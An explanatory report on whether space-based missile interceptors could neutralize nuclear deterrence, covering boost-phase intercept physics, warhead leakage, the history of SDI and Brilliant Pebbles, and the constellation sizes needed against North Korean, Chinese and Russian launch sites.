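# Space-based missile defense and whether it could neutralize nuclear deterrence

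## What would a shield in orbit have to do to end nuclear deterrence?

Space-based missile defense is the use of satellites to destroy ballistic missiles in flight. Most proposals rely on the space-based interceptor, a satellite in low orbit carrying a rocket-propelled vehicle that destroys a missile by colliding with it. *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (Stein, Lewis and Lair, 2026) traces the idea to a 1961 US Air Force program. It drew the most attention in the 1980s as part of President Ronald Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, and it returned in January 2025, when President Donald Trump ordered the program that became Golden Dome. No country has such interceptors in service.

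No country can stop a large nuclear missile attack. Nuclear-armed states rely instead on deterrence, which means persuading an adversary that the penalty for acting would outweigh the gain. A working shield would weaken deterrence, because a country that could shoot down any missile its rival fired would have much less to fear from retaliation.

### Why retaliation restrains a stronger power

Deterrence between nuclear powers depends on the second strike, which is nuclear retaliation by a country that has already been attacked. If enough of that country's weapons survive to devastate the attacker, striking first is suicidal however well the first strike goes. Strategists in the 1960s called this ability assured destruction, or mutual assured destruction when both sides had it.

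Deterrence therefore depends on how many weapons would survive, and states work hard to protect them. The United States divides its weapons among missiles in hardened silos, submarines and bombers. Russia and China also put missiles on trucks that move between hiding places. Britain relies on submarines alone. Submarines are the hardest to find, and one can carry as many as 200 warheads.

In an interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, described the political effect of nuclear deterrence. Winter-Levy drew on the theorists Thomas Schelling and Robert Jervis, who held that disputes between nuclear powers depend less on which side is richer or better armed than on which side cares more about the outcome and will accept a higher risk of nuclear war. The US economy is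 about 15 times the size of Russia's and US conventional forces are far superior, yet the United States cannot dictate to Russia on matters that Russian leaders regard as vital, such as their country's territory or their government's survival.

The war in Ukraine shows both the restraint and its limits. Early in the war, President Vladimir Putin announced a special alert for Russia's nuclear forces. According to the *Introduction* to a *Texas National Security Review* roundtable on emerging technologies, the nuclear risk led the Biden administration to signal more clearly which advanced weapons it would withhold from Ukraine and to slow deliveries. The administration still continued to arm Ukraine. Nuclear weapons limit how much pressure rivals can put on a country that has them, but they leave room for a good deal, including sanctions and proxy wars.

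Lalwani listed three ways to remove that ceiling. A country could destroy all of its rival's nuclear weapons before they left the ground, which strategists call a counterforce strike. It could cut the communications through which the rival's leaders would order retaliation. Or it could build missile defenses good enough that the threat of retaliation no longer deterred it. Missile defense has the advantage over the other two that the defender need not find hidden submarines and trucks in advance, since the weapons become detectable when they launch.

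Interest in the question has grown with the prospect that one country might pull far ahead in artificial intelligence and automated industry. Such a lead could make a country much richer and its conventional forces much stronger, but would not by itself remove a rival's nuclear threat. Winter-Levy argued that as long as the rival could still retaliate, the leading country would have to restrain itself, much as the United States does with Russia now.

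### From launch to impact

An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) is a land-based missile that can reach another continent, and its engines burn for only a small part of the flight. The American Physical Society panel study *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) estimates that an ICBM would take about 40 minutes to fly the roughly 11,000 km from North Korea to Boston.

The flight begins with the boost phase, when the engines burn for three to five minutes and the missile climbs and gathers speed, trailing a bright plume of hot exhaust. After the engines stop, a missile with several warheads uses a small final stage, called the post-boost vehicle, which steers onto one course after another and releases a warhead or a decoy on each. The coast through space, or midcourse, lasts another 20 to 30 minutes on the North Korean routes. Re-entry begins when the warheads meet the atmosphere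 at an altitude of about 100 km, and lasts a minute or less.

A defender has the most time to intercept a warhead during midcourse, but that is also when the warhead is hardest to identify. With no air to slow them down, light decoys, spent rocket stages and scraps of insulation follow the same path as the heavy warhead. The defender has to pick out the warhead or shoot at everything. The atmosphere strips away the light decoys only in the last ten seconds or so before the warhead explodes. An interceptor that waits until then must be based close to the target, so this kind of defense can protect a city or a military base but not a continent.

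An interceptor that strikes during the boost phase does not have to sort warheads from decoys, because they are all still on one missile and a single hit removes them all. The missile's exhaust makes it easy to see, and it is moving more slowly than its warheads will later. It consists largely of fuel tanks or motor casings under heavy strain, which a collision can wreck. Which city the missile was heading for also makes little difference, so one system could in principle protect a whole country.

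The advantage of hitting a missile before it releases its warheads lasts only a short time. Stein and colleagues use the example of the SS-18, a Soviet-designed missile that Russia still has in service and that can carry ten warheads. Advocates of orbital defense in 1990 allowed about 600 seconds from launch to the release of the last warhead, and they treated that whole period as time in which to intercept. The engines burn for only about 245 to 264 seconds. On the 600-second schedule, an interceptor that struck at 595 seconds would arrive after nine warheads had been released, and the tenth would probably still land in the interior of the United States. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, settled on 100 seconds after the engines stop as the latest point at which an intercept is useful, though even that is too late for many missiles.

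A hit during boost can also leave the warhead intact. The missile stops accelerating, so the warhead falls short, possibly onto an ally or a populated area along the flight path. Stein and colleagues note that to keep it off friendly territory, the interceptor usually has to strike several seconds to several tens of seconds before the engines would have stopped.

The short time available limits where interceptors can be based. The Physical Society's panel found that a rocket fired from land, sea or air must typically start within about 500 km of the intercept point, reach 5 km per second or more, and launch less than a minute after sensors detect the missile. For safety, its base must also be at least 100 to 200 km outside hostile borders. North Korea is a comparatively favorable case because it is small and has sea on two sides. Even there, the panel concluded that interceptors on land,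 ships or aircraft would have little or no ability to defend the entire continental United States against the Hwasong-18, a solid-fuel missile that a defender would have to hit within 145 seconds of launch.

Russia and China are far larger, and China has built about 320 silos in three desert fields since 2020. No US ship or aircraft at a safe distance could reach a missile rising from the deep interior in time. A satellite can, because its orbit takes it over central Asia. But it moves out of range within minutes, so an orbital defense needs a great many interceptors to keep a few in the right place.

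### How much gets through, and how much deters

*World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that nine countries held about 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026, and that Russia and the United States owned almost 86 percent of them. The breakdown below comes from *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), a running tally that now has figures for 2026.

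| Country | Total inventory | Military stockpile | Deployed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 5,420 | 4,400 | 1,796 |
| United States | 5,042 | 3,700 | 1,770 |
| China | 620 | 620 | 34 |

The total includes retired warheads awaiting dismantlement, which the stockpile leaves out. The last column counts only warheads on missiles or at bases with operational forces. All of these are outside estimates, and they have become harder to check since New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired without a replacement in February 2026. China's deployed figure is low because it stores nearly all its warheads apart from the missiles. The Pentagon expects the Chinese total to pass 1,000 by 2030. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, consider that feasible but dependent on how many silos China fills and how many warheads it puts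 on each missile.

Suppose 1,000 warheads are on their way, after any losses from a first strike. Leakage is the share of them that get through the defense. If the defense stops 90 percent, 100 warheads arrive, and if it stops 99 percent, 10 arrive. At the same rates, 62 or about 6 warheads would get through if China launched its whole stockpile of 620, and about 180 or 18 would get through if Russia launched all 1,796 of its deployed warheads.

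Stopping every warhead is much harder than these averages suggest. A defense that stopped 99.9 percent of 1,000 warheads would miss one on average, but if each interception succeeded or failed independently, the chance of stopping them all would be only about 37 percent (0.999 to the power of 1,000). To raise that chance to 90 percent, the failure rate would have to fall to about one in 9,500.

Interception in the boost phase gives the defender fewer targets, because it hits missiles before they release their warheads. If the 1,000 warheads rode on 100 missiles, with ten on each, a 90 percent defense would miss ten missiles, and 100 warheads would still arrive. Stopping every missile is a little less unlikely with only 100 targets, but each miss lets through ten warheads. The calculation also favors the defender by assuming that each interception succeeds or fails independently. One software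 fault or unforeseen countermeasure could affect every interceptor at once, and no country can rehearse against a thousand hostile missiles.

Published judgments differ widely on whether 10 or 100 warheads would be enough to deter. The physicists' panel estimated that one warhead over a major US city could kill a million people and reduce 100 square miles to rubble. Winter-Levy thought that if a single submarine escaped, the attacker probably could not win in any meaningful sense.

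Chinese leaders long planned on similar lines. Mao Zedong told the Soviet ambassador in 1958 that four hydrogen bombs could completely destroy a country like West Germany. *China's Nuclear Buildup* (Zhang 2026), a study based on Chinese-language sources, shows that Beijing still applied this standard in the 1980s, when it judged its force sufficient and stopped adding to it once it could strike back at Soviet cities. As late as 2019 China had only about 290 warheads. Zhang attributes the growth since then chiefly to worry that US counterforce strikes and missile defenses could leave China too few warheads to retaliate. On that reading, China has enlarged its arsenal without concluding that deterrence requires more damage. Britain and France have also settled for a few hundred warheads each.

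Robert McNamara, the US defense secretary for most of the 1960s, set a far higher threshold for deterrence. He told Congress late in the decade that the United States could deter the Soviet Union if it could destroy a fifth to a quarter of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. If a shield stopped 99 percent of a 1,000-warhead attack on the United States, the ten warheads that got through would kill about 3 percent of Americans, assuming a million deaths each. By McNamara's test, the attacker would no longer be capable of assured destruction.

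Nobody has measured the threshold, but the lower figures seem the better guide to whether a strong country could impose its will on a weaker nuclear one. McNamara was deciding how large a force to buy, so he had reason to leave a wide margin. But few disputes in which a president might try to force terms on Russia or China would be worth losing even one or two American cities. The higher figures become more relevant if leaders already believe that nuclear war is coming whatever they do, because being hit by ten warheads might then seem the least bad outcome.

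### Three different goals

Much of the disagreement over missile defense comes from people having different tasks in mind. When Trump presented Golden Dome in May 2025, he promised "forever ending the missile threat to the American homeland" (Scientific American, *Why Some Experts Call Trump’s ‘Golden Dome’ Missile Shield a Dangerous Fantasy*, 2025). A year later, the Congressional Budget Office estimated the cost of a possible version whose orbital layer would engage ten ICBMs launched nearly at once. Scientific American's *The Pentagon wants thousands of missile interceptors in orbit* points out that such a system would not be built to stop a large Russian or Chinese strike. The Budget Office said that the whole $1.2 trillion system would not be an "impenetrable shield" against an all-out attack, The Washington Times (2026) reported.

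For most of the past quarter century, the official US aim has been to stop a small attack, such as a handful of North Korean missiles or a single missile that a Russian or Chinese crew fired by mistake. Trachtenberg, who favors broader defenses, writes in *Defending America* (2025) that after President George W. Bush left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, successive administrations kept a relatively consistent policy of building defenses against states such as North Korea without trying to counter Russia or China. Congress loosened the formal limit in 2016 by striking the word "limited" from its description of the threat.

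Even this modest aim requires high reliability. If an enemy launches ten single-warhead missiles, a defense with a 90 percent chance of stopping each one has only about a 35 percent chance of stopping them all. Firing two independent shots at each missile, each with a 90 percent chance of success, would raise the chance of stopping each missile to 99 percent and the chance of stopping all ten to about 90 percent. A defender can plausibly afford the extra interceptors for ten targets.

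A shield could also be meant to limit the damage from a large attack, and it would not need to reach a particular interception rate to be useful. If it stopped half of 1,000 warheads, 500 fewer would explode, and many more people might survive. Because deterrence could fail through accident or miscalculation, there can be a serious case for such a shield even if many warheads would get through. But the country would still be ruined, and a government that expected 500 warheads to arrive, or even 100, would have almost as much reason to avoid the war as one with no shield.

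To end deterrence, a shield would have to cancel retaliation altogether, which is far more demanding. It would have to reduce the expected damage to a level that the defender's leaders would accept in exchange for getting their way. On the views of Mao or Winter-Levy, that means a few warheads at most and perhaps none. The shield would have to do this against everything that survived a first strike, including weapons not carried by ballistic missiles, and after the rival had spent years studying it and preparing to defeat it. The Physical Society's panel said of ICBM defense in general that it gives decisive protection only once it is "nearly perfect."

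A shield could free a country from nuclear threats only if the country's leaders were confident before a crisis that it would work. Their only evidence then would be simulations and tests against a small number of target missiles that their own government had launched. Limiting damage does not require this confidence, because a shield that intercepted some warheads would reduce the damage even if leaders had doubted it beforehand.

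## What came of the Strategic Defense Initiative and Brilliant Pebbles?

The Strategic Defense Initiative ran for ten years and deployed no weapons in space. Its planners began with lasers, moved on to large satellites carrying many interceptors, and ended with Brilliant Pebbles, a constellation of thousands of small interceptors that closely resembles what the Pentagon wants to build now. The government stopped the work in 1993, before anyone had tried to hit a missile with one of these small interceptors.

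### Before Star Wars

In 1960 the Pentagon's research agency reviewed missile defense technology in a study called Project Defender. *The Rise and Fall of Brilliant Pebbles* (Baucom 2004), a history by the Missile Defense Agency's historian, quotes a Defender paper on computer simulations of 50-pound interceptors that homed in on infrared light. The simulated interceptors passed within a foot or two of the target ICBM, which made collision a practical way to destroy it. Engineers had assumed that an interceptor would miss by 100 or 200 feet and would therefore need a nuclear warhead. The infrared-guided interceptors would need no explosive, because a pound of material struck at ICBM speed releases as much energy as six pounds of TNT.

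The paper also described the main difficulties. An orbital defense would need many thousands of interceptors, and whether a country could afford them would depend heavily on the equipment's reliability and the enemy's countermeasures.

The Air Force took up the idea in 1961 with a project called BAMBI (Ballistic Missile Boost Intercept). According to Stein and colleagues, the Air Force wanted a competitor to the Army's ground-based Nike interceptors. Naval Gazing's *Military Spaceflight* (2025), an essay on a military history blog, describes a plan for 500 satellites that would spread large mesh nets in the path of rising missiles. The project ended because launches cost too much and nobody knew how to keep the Soviet Union from shooting the satellites down.

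Orbital defense returned to the center of US policy on March 23, 1983, when Reagan announced a large research program to find out whether missile defense was feasible. Some analysts feared that the Soviet Union would soon be able to cripple US nuclear forces in a first strike and still have enough weapons left to destroy American cities. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had urged Reagan a month earlier to put more emphasis on defense. In April 1984, the Pentagon created an office to run the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which the press called "Star Wars". The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited federal programs for Congress, put the program's cost through fiscal 1993 at over $30 billion.

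### Lasers and particle beams

Lasers attracted the early planners because light crosses 2,000 km in less than a hundredth of a second. An interceptor flying at 6 km per second would need more than five minutes to cover that distance, and most missiles would have finished their boost phase by then.

To destroy a missile, the beam would have to stay on one spot until the skin weakened and the stresses of flight tore the missile apart. The time this takes is called the dwell time. It depends on the laser's brightness, which is the power that the laser sends into a given angle. A more powerful laser is brighter, and so is one with a larger mirror or a shorter wavelength, because its beam spreads less. If F is the energy that each unit of the missile's surface must absorb, R is the range and B is the brightness, then

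dwell time = F × R² / B

and doubling the range makes the dwell time four times as long.

*Debate on APS Directed-Energy Weapons Study* (Canavan, Bloembergen and Patel, 1987) discusses a 20-megawatt orbiting laser with a ten-meter mirror. It would be a chemical laser, powered by a reaction between gases such as hydrogen and fluorine. Its brightness would be roughly 2 × 10²⁰ watts per steradian, the unit of solid angle. If a missile with a protective coating failed after absorbing 20 kilojoules per square centimeter, an illustrative figure, the laser would need about four seconds to destroy it from 2,000 km away and about one second from 1,000 km.

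A laser that needed four seconds to destroy each missile could destroy at most about 60 during a 250-second boost phase, assuming it took no time to re-aim. The Soviet Union had about 1,400 ICBMs in the late 1980s. If it had launched them all together, the United States would have needed more than 20 such lasers within range at the time to destroy them all, and many more in orbit elsewhere.

No such laser existed. The American Physical Society convened a study group that included scientists from weapons laboratories. *Report to the APS of the Study Group on Science and Technology* (Bloembergen, Patel and Avizonis, 1987) estimated that every candidate weapon needed at least a hundredfold improvement in power and beam quality. It also estimated that, even in the best case, learning whether such weapons could be effective and survive attack would take a decade or more of intensive research.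 The gaps for three of the lasers are shown below, using a figure for chemical lasers that the study's leaders later corrected.

| Laser | Demonstrated by 1987 | Needed for missile defense |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, continuous infrared beam | Just over 1 megawatt | About 20 megawatts |
| Excimer, pulsed ultraviolet beam | About 10 kilojoules per pulse | At least 100,000 kilojoules per pulse |
| Free-electron, light from a beam of electrons | About 1 megawatt at peak | 100,000 to 1,000,000 megawatts at peak |

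The excimer and free-electron lasers would have stood on the ground and bounced their beams off mirrors in orbit. The study group also considered using accelerators in space to fire beams of hydrogen atoms, which could penetrate a missile and wreck its structure or electronics. Existing accelerators fell short by a factor of about 100 in both voltage and the share of time the beam was on. X-ray lasers powered by nuclear explosions had worked in a test, but the group thought it unproven that they could become a useful weapon.

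Gregory Canavan, a physicist at Los Alamos National Laboratory, thought the study was too pessimistic and found a mistake in it. The summary said that chemical lasers fell short by a factor of 100, although the body of the report recorded an output of over 1 megawatt. Bloembergen and Patel accepted the correction and reduced the gap to a factor of 20. They added that the design that had reached this power could not be scaled up much further, so engineers would have to start over with a different one.

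Canavan also argued that a larger number of weaker lasers in low orbits would be enough, since they would fire at shorter range. Bloembergen and Patel replied that low orbits would make the lasers easier to attack. Canavan calculated that a missile fitted with a heat shield could carry only 30 to 50 percent of its usual warheads, while Bloembergen and Patel assumed a thinner shield and arrived at 60 to 70 percent. Canavan's corrections made the chemical laser look closer to usable, but it would still need fast aiming and precise beams that nobody had demonstrated at full scale.

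By then the program's managers had decided that any defense they could build soon would destroy its targets by colliding with them. According to Baucom, it was already becoming clear in 1984 that beam weapons were immature and would cost far too much to develop in the near term. The Army's Homing Overlay Experiment in June 1984 and a test in space in 1986 made the managers more confident in using collisions.

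### From garages to pebbles

Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's defense secretary, approved a first design in September 1987. This "Phase I" system included ground-based interceptors and several hundred large satellites, known as garages, that would each hold about ten interceptors. The garages were expensive, and a single Soviet anti-satellite weapon could destroy one and everything inside it. By April 1988 the estimated cost of Phase I had risen from $40–60 billion to $75–100 billion.

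Lowell Wood, a physicist at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, proposed that each interceptor orbit alone, with its own sensors and computer, instead of grouping them in orbiting garages. An enemy would then have to attack thousands of small objects one by one. Wood called the interceptors "brilliant pebbles" because earlier homing interceptors were known as "smart rocks".

Wood told a conference in March 1988 that an effective pebble could weigh as little as 1.5 to 2.5 kg. Its parts would be only slightly more advanced than those in video cameras and office workstations, and mass production might bring the price down to $100,000 each. He considered about 7,000 pebbles a reasonable number. Stopping the worst imaginable Soviet attack might require 100,000, which would cost $10 billion at that price, excluding launch costs.

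The pebbles would orbit about 400 km above the Earth. Until an attack, each would sit in a "life jacket", a protective outer satellite that supplied power, communications and temperature control and watched for missile launches. Once a launch was visible, commanders on the ground would have to authorize firing. The pebbles would relay that order from one to the next, which the program expected to take a few seconds. Each pebble would then pick a target based partly on its neighbors' positions, drop its life jacket and steer into the missile's path.

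Several groups of experts examined the design in 1989. JASON, a panel of scientists that advises the government, found no obvious obstacle to building pebbles that worked, but warned that parts available at the time might not perform well enough, that commercial electronics might fail near nuclear explosions, and that countermeasures were a serious threat. The Defense Science Board also found no fundamental flaw. In a cost review, the program and the Air Force estimated that pebbles would reduce the cost of Phase I from $69 billion to $55 billion. GAO's *SDI Needs Stable Design and Adequate Testing* records that the program rebuilt its plans around pebbles in January 1990.

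By May 1989, estimates had risen from Wood's $100,000 per pebble to between $250,000 and $1 million. Henry Cooper, who became director of the program in July 1990, later gave a figure of $11 billion in 1991 dollars for a constellation of 1,000, including launch, 20 years of operation and one replacement for each pebble. That is $11 million for each place in the constellation, 110 times Wood's figure, although Wood had counted only the hardware. The pebbles also became heavier, and the vehicle that Livermore built for a flight test in 1992 weighed 30 kg.

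### Three flights

Livermore's pebble hardware flew three times, on small rockets that did not reach orbit. The first flight, on August 25, 1990, was meant to show that a pebble's sensors could find and follow a burning rocket stage. An explosive bolt fired too early and the rocket's protective cover tore out the radio equipment, so the data stopped after 81 seconds. The fault lay outside the pebble, but GAO's *Strategic Defense Initiative* (1991) reported that it delayed the tests by ten months. GAO also objected that the program would pay contractors to improve the pebble before Livermore had fully shown that the concept worked. The program later reduced this overlap.

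After one of the first two flights, the program announced that the test had been 90 percent successful. According to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Brilliant Pebbles Program* (1994), GAO found that managers had lowered the test's goals without saying so and had calculated the 90 percent from the lower goals. GAO considered the claim significantly overstated when measured against the original goals.

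The third flight, on October 22, 1992, was the most ambitious. The plan was for the pebble to accelerate to 2 km per second and pass within ten meters of a target that had just fired its engine, but not to hit it. Pieces began to fall off the launch rocket 17 seconds after liftoff, and safety officers destroyed it at 55 seconds.

The program had so little flight data that it had to estimate the pebbles' effectiveness by computer simulation. GAO's *Strategic Defense Initiative* (1992) describes some of the results. In one simulation, pebbles stopped about 69 of the 79 Iraqi missile launches that the Air Force had recorded in the 1991 Gulf War. In another, they stopped almost two-thirds of the missiles launched from a submarine off the US coast.

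The auditors stressed that nobody had yet built and tested a complete pebble, so the simulations had to assume how well it would perform. Analysts typically gave each pebble an 80 or 90 percent chance of destroying its target, and sometimes 100 percent. That chance is the product of the chances of success at every step, such as detecting the missile, tracking it and hitting it. If there were five steps, each with a 90 percent chance of success, the pebble would destroy its target only 59 percent of the time. One contractor had made no allowance for hardware failures, and some simulations assumed that every pebble would separate properly from its life jacket.

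These assumptions greatly affect the size of the constellation. If each pebble has a 90 percent chance of success, one pebble gives a 90 percent chance of stopping a missile. If each has a 59 percent chance, two independent shots give a chance of about 83 percent, and a third shot is needed to exceed 90 percent. A defender who had planned on 90 percent per pebble would then need about three times as many pebbles within reach of the launch site.

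GAO cited a recent example of a misleading simulation. After a Boeing 767 crashed in Thailand in 1991, a flight simulator recreation indicated that the pilot could have kept control. Wind tunnel tests later showed that the simulator's software was wrong. In the corrected simulation, the aircraft rolled onto its back before a pilot could react. Cooper replied to the auditors that simulations were normal at this stage of a program and that test data would gradually replace the assumptions. His answer was reasonable, and GAO agreed that no other method was available yet. The contractors' test flights, which would have supplied the data, were scheduled for 1994 and 1995.

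### Cancellation

The pebbles lost their original purpose as the Cold War ended. In January 1991, President George H. W. Bush redirected SDI toward defending against accidental or unauthorized launches and small attacks from any country. According to the Inspector General's report, this change reduced the planned constellation from about 4,000 pebbles to about 1,000.

Iraq's missile attacks in the Gulf War that winter increased support for missile defense in Congress. But the Democrats who controlled Congress were much more willing to pay for ground-based interceptors, which the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed in small numbers, than for space-based ones, which it banned. They compromised with the administration in the Missile Defense Act of 1991. The law called for "robust funding" of research on follow-on technologies, including pebbles, but left pebbles out of the first system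 the Pentagon was to deploy.

Cooper still gave the pebbles high priority. At a hearing in April 1992, Sam Nunn, the chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, accused Cooper of favoring them over the ground-based system that Congress had ordered. Congress then cut the annual budget for space-based interceptors from $465 million to $300 million and wrote compliance with the treaty into the program's goals. The Clinton administration reduced the pebbles to a technology project early in 1993, and that May it declared the "end of the Star Wars era". On December 1 the Pentagon told the contractors to stop work. It had spent nearly $1.1 billion on the pebbles since October 1989.

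Supporters have long argued that politicians threw away a system that would have worked. In *Congressional Misperceptions and the SDI Battle of the Budget*, Cooper (1992) blamed much of the misunderstanding in Congress on a flawed analysis by the Congressional Budget Office. Cooper later claimed that pebbles could have entered service as early as 1996 with full funding and without the treaty. High Frontier, a group that campaigns for missile defense, says the government "banished and ignored" the technology for 30 years.

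Supporters of Brilliant Pebbles are largely right that politics ended the program. Congress excluded it from its deployment plan in 1991, long before the main tests were due. The Inspector General found that the program was well run and attributed its end mainly to Congress, which allowed $35 million for fiscal 1994 after the Pentagon had asked for $640 million. The order to stop work cited tight budgets, which left room for only one program to develop a kill vehicle for use above the atmosphere, and did not mention any technical failure.

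There is much less evidence that the pebbles would have worked. The best evidence comes from Clementine, a probe that the Pentagon and NASA launched toward the Moon in January 1994. Program staff had conceived it two years earlier, when they feared their technology would never fly. Its cameras and sensors came from the pebbles, and all 23 of the lightweight technologies on board worked properly. The probe also completed one lunar orbit without control from the ground. Cooper wrote in 2001 that Clementine had proved nearly all the hardware and software of the first pebbles fit for space.

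Clementine survived in space and photographed the Moon, but a pebble would also have to spot a missile against the Earth, coordinate with other pebbles on which of them should attack it, and hit it while it was still accelerating. Clementine tested none of these tasks. It was supposed to fly past an asteroid next, at a distance of about 100 km, but a computer malfunction fired its thrusters for 11 minutes and used up the fuel.

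In 2007, the Missile Defense Agency launched a later satellite, the Near Field Infrared Experiment (NFIRE), to observe the exhaust of rising rockets from close range. These observations help engineers find the body of a missile within its bright plume. Early plans had included a small kill vehicle, but the agency removed it before launch.

Technical limits explain why the program gave up on lasers as its first weapon, but not why the pebbles ended, since the 1989 reviewers had thought them worth developing. Cost probably contributed. Pebbles were cheaper than garages but had become far more expensive than Wood had promised, and nobody had shown they could meet the Reagan administration's rule that a defense must cost less to expand than the missiles needed to overcome it.

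The collapse of the Soviet Union seems to be the most important cause of Brilliant Pebbles' cancellation, because it made the political decision easy. While the United States feared thousands of Soviet warheads, a president could argue for breaking the ABM Treaty and spending $55 billion. Once the threat was a few missiles, Congress could choose a ground-based system that was legal and closer to being ready. The supporters' case also concerns a much smaller system than Reagan had in mind. The pebbles that Cooper hoped to have in orbit by 1996 were the first of about 1,000 intended to stop limited attacks, and the Pentagon had by then stopped planning for a defense against a full Soviet strike.

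## Why does stopping a few missiles take thousands of orbiting interceptors?

A satellite in low orbit cannot stay above a missile field. At an altitude of 300 km, it travels at about 7.7 km per second and circles the Earth every 90 minutes while the Earth turns beneath it. To stay over one place, it would have to orbit above the equator at nearly 36,000 km, much too far away to intercept a missile in its boost phase. A defender therefore needs enough interceptors in low orbit that whenever one moves out of range, another moves in. At any moment, almost all of them are out of range, above oceans or other countries.

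The absentee ratio is the number of interceptors in orbit for each one within reach of a given launch site at a given moment. If the ratio is 1,000, a defender who wants four interceptors within reach of the site at all times must keep 4,000 in orbit. Stein and colleagues calculate the ratio with a model that Canavan and Edward Teller published in 1990 to argue for Brilliant Pebbles.

### From seconds to satellites

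One of their cases is a North Korean missile base disguised as a golf course, which they think has room for four truck-mounted ICBMs. They assume each missile burns for 100 seconds. North Korea may not be able to build such fast-burn missiles yet, but the case clearly shows the effect of burn time.

The intercept window is the missile's burn time minus the time the defender takes to fire after launch. If the defender fires 30 seconds after the missiles launch, 70 seconds remain before their engines stop. An interceptor with a burnout velocity of 4 km per second can cover 280 km in that time. Because the interceptor is already moving along its orbit, the 280 km is measured from the point where the orbit would otherwise have carried it.

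The size of the launch area also matters, because an interceptor that is slightly too far from one missile may still reach another on the near side of the base. The model allows for this by adding the area's radius:

reach = burnout velocity × (burn time − release time) + radius of the launch area

The launch pads at the North Korean base lie within 0.15 km of their center, so the reach is still about 280 km. An interceptor must be inside a circle of that radius to hit one of the missiles. The circle's area is π × reach², or about 247,000 square km, roughly the size of the United Kingdom.

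The constellation as a whole covers far more ground. A satellite whose orbit tilts 42.9° from the equator swings between 42.9° north, the latitude of North Korea's northern edge, and 42.9° south. It cannot stay in the northern half, because every orbit crosses the equator. The area of the band between those latitudes is

band area = 4π × R² × sin(L)

where R is the Earth's radius, about 6,378 km, and L is the highest latitude covered. For L = 42.9°, the band covers 348 million square km, about two-thirds of the Earth's surface.

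Dividing the band by the circle gives the absentee ratio, and π cancels out:

absentee ratio = 4 × R² × sin(L) / reach²

For the North Korean base the ratio is about 1,411. If the enemy launches a salvo of n missiles and the defender wants one interceptor for each, the constellation needs

N = n × 4 × R² × sin(L) / reach²

interceptors. For four missiles that is about 5,600, of which four would be close enough to do anything when the attack came.

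### Silo fields in China and Russia

Stein and colleagues apply the same formula to the silo field at Hami, in northwestern China, which has 110 silos within about 25 km of its center. The Pentagon expects China to fill its northern silos with solid-fuel missiles of the DF-31 family. Nobody outside China has published a full record of how long these missiles burn, so Stein and colleagues estimate a burn time of 190 seconds based on similar missiles.

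Their third case is the Sarmat, the large liquid-fuel missile that Russia is developing to replace the SS-18. They assume that Russia puts one in each of the 34 silos at Dombarovsky, near the border with Kazakhstan. Its burn time is also unknown, so they use the SS-18's 245 seconds.

The table shows their results for interceptors with a burnout velocity of 4 km per second and a release time of 30 seconds. The reach and absentee ratio follow from the formula.

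| | North Korean base | Hami | Dombarovsky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missiles in the salvo | 4 | 110 | 34 |
| Latest useful intercept, seconds after launch | 100 | 190 | 345 |
| Reach | 280 km | 665 km | 1,312 km |
| Absentee ratio | 1,411 | 248 | 78 |
| Interceptors needed | 5,646 | 27,319 | 2,646 |
| Cost to build and launch | $24.3 billion | $117.7 billion | $11.4 billion |
| Yearly cost of replacements | $4.9 billion | $23.5 billion | $2.3 billion |

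These cost estimates assume that each satellite costs $1.3 million to build, which Stein and colleagues describe as the extreme low end, and that a fifth of the constellation needs replacing every year.

The defender needs 2,646 interceptors for 34 Sarmats, only about half as many as for four fast-burn missiles. This is partly because the Sarmat's engines burn longer, but mostly because the Sarmat case uses a looser definition of success. It allows an interceptor to strike up to 100 seconds after the engines stop, by which time many of the missile's warheads may already be on their way. Stein and colleagues expect many warheads to get through this defense. If the interceptor had to strike before the engines stopped, its reach would fall to 912 km and the defender would need about 5,500 interceptors.

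### What a few seconds are worth

The number of interceptors needed is proportional to the number of missiles launched together. The American Physical Society's panel also found that ten missiles require about ten times as many interceptors as one. The time available for an intercept has a stronger effect, because each interceptor's reach depends on it and the size of the constellation varies with the inverse square of that reach. For a small launch area, halving the time quadruples the number of interceptors needed.

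The next table applies the formula to the 110 missiles at Hami, again assuming interceptors that fly at 4 km per second. The 190-second column uses the burn time that Stein and colleagues assumed, and the 100-second column shows the result if China replaced these missiles with fast-burn ones.

| Release time | Interceptors for a 190-second burn | Interceptors for a 100-second burn |
|---|---|---|
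| 15 seconds | 23,000 | 91,000 |
| 30 seconds | 27,300 | 130,000 |
| 45 seconds | 33,000 | 201,000 |
| 75 seconds | 51,400 | 773,000 |

With a release time of 30 seconds, the shorter burn raises the number of interceptors required from about 27,300 to about 130,000, even if China adds no missiles.

The 75-second row allows only half a minute for a person to decide whether to fire. According to *Space-based Missile Defense* (Wright, 2026), early-warning satellites cannot reliably detect a solid-fuel missile until about 30 seconds after launch, when it has climbed to 7 km. The defender then needs about 15 seconds of tracking to estimate where an interceptor could meet the missile, so the earliest practical release time is 45 seconds after launch, if the system fires automatically. A liquid-fuel missile climbs more slowly, and the Physical Society's panel put the earliest release time for one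 at 65 seconds.

Wright argues that firing at the first opportunity would often be unwise. Between 30 and 45 seconds after launch, the missile travels less than 10 km, so the defender learns little about what kind of missile it is or where it is going. With so few interceptors in range, a shot at a harmless rocket could leave none for a real attack. By 75 seconds, a solid-fuel missile has traveled about 70 km and finished its first stage, so its later path is much easier to predict. Lamb (2026) estimates in *The "Golden Dome"* that a defender who takes 30 seconds to assess the launch needs 4,000 interceptors for one solid-fuel missile. The Physical Society's panel had estimated a minimum of 1,600 if the defender fires almost automatically.

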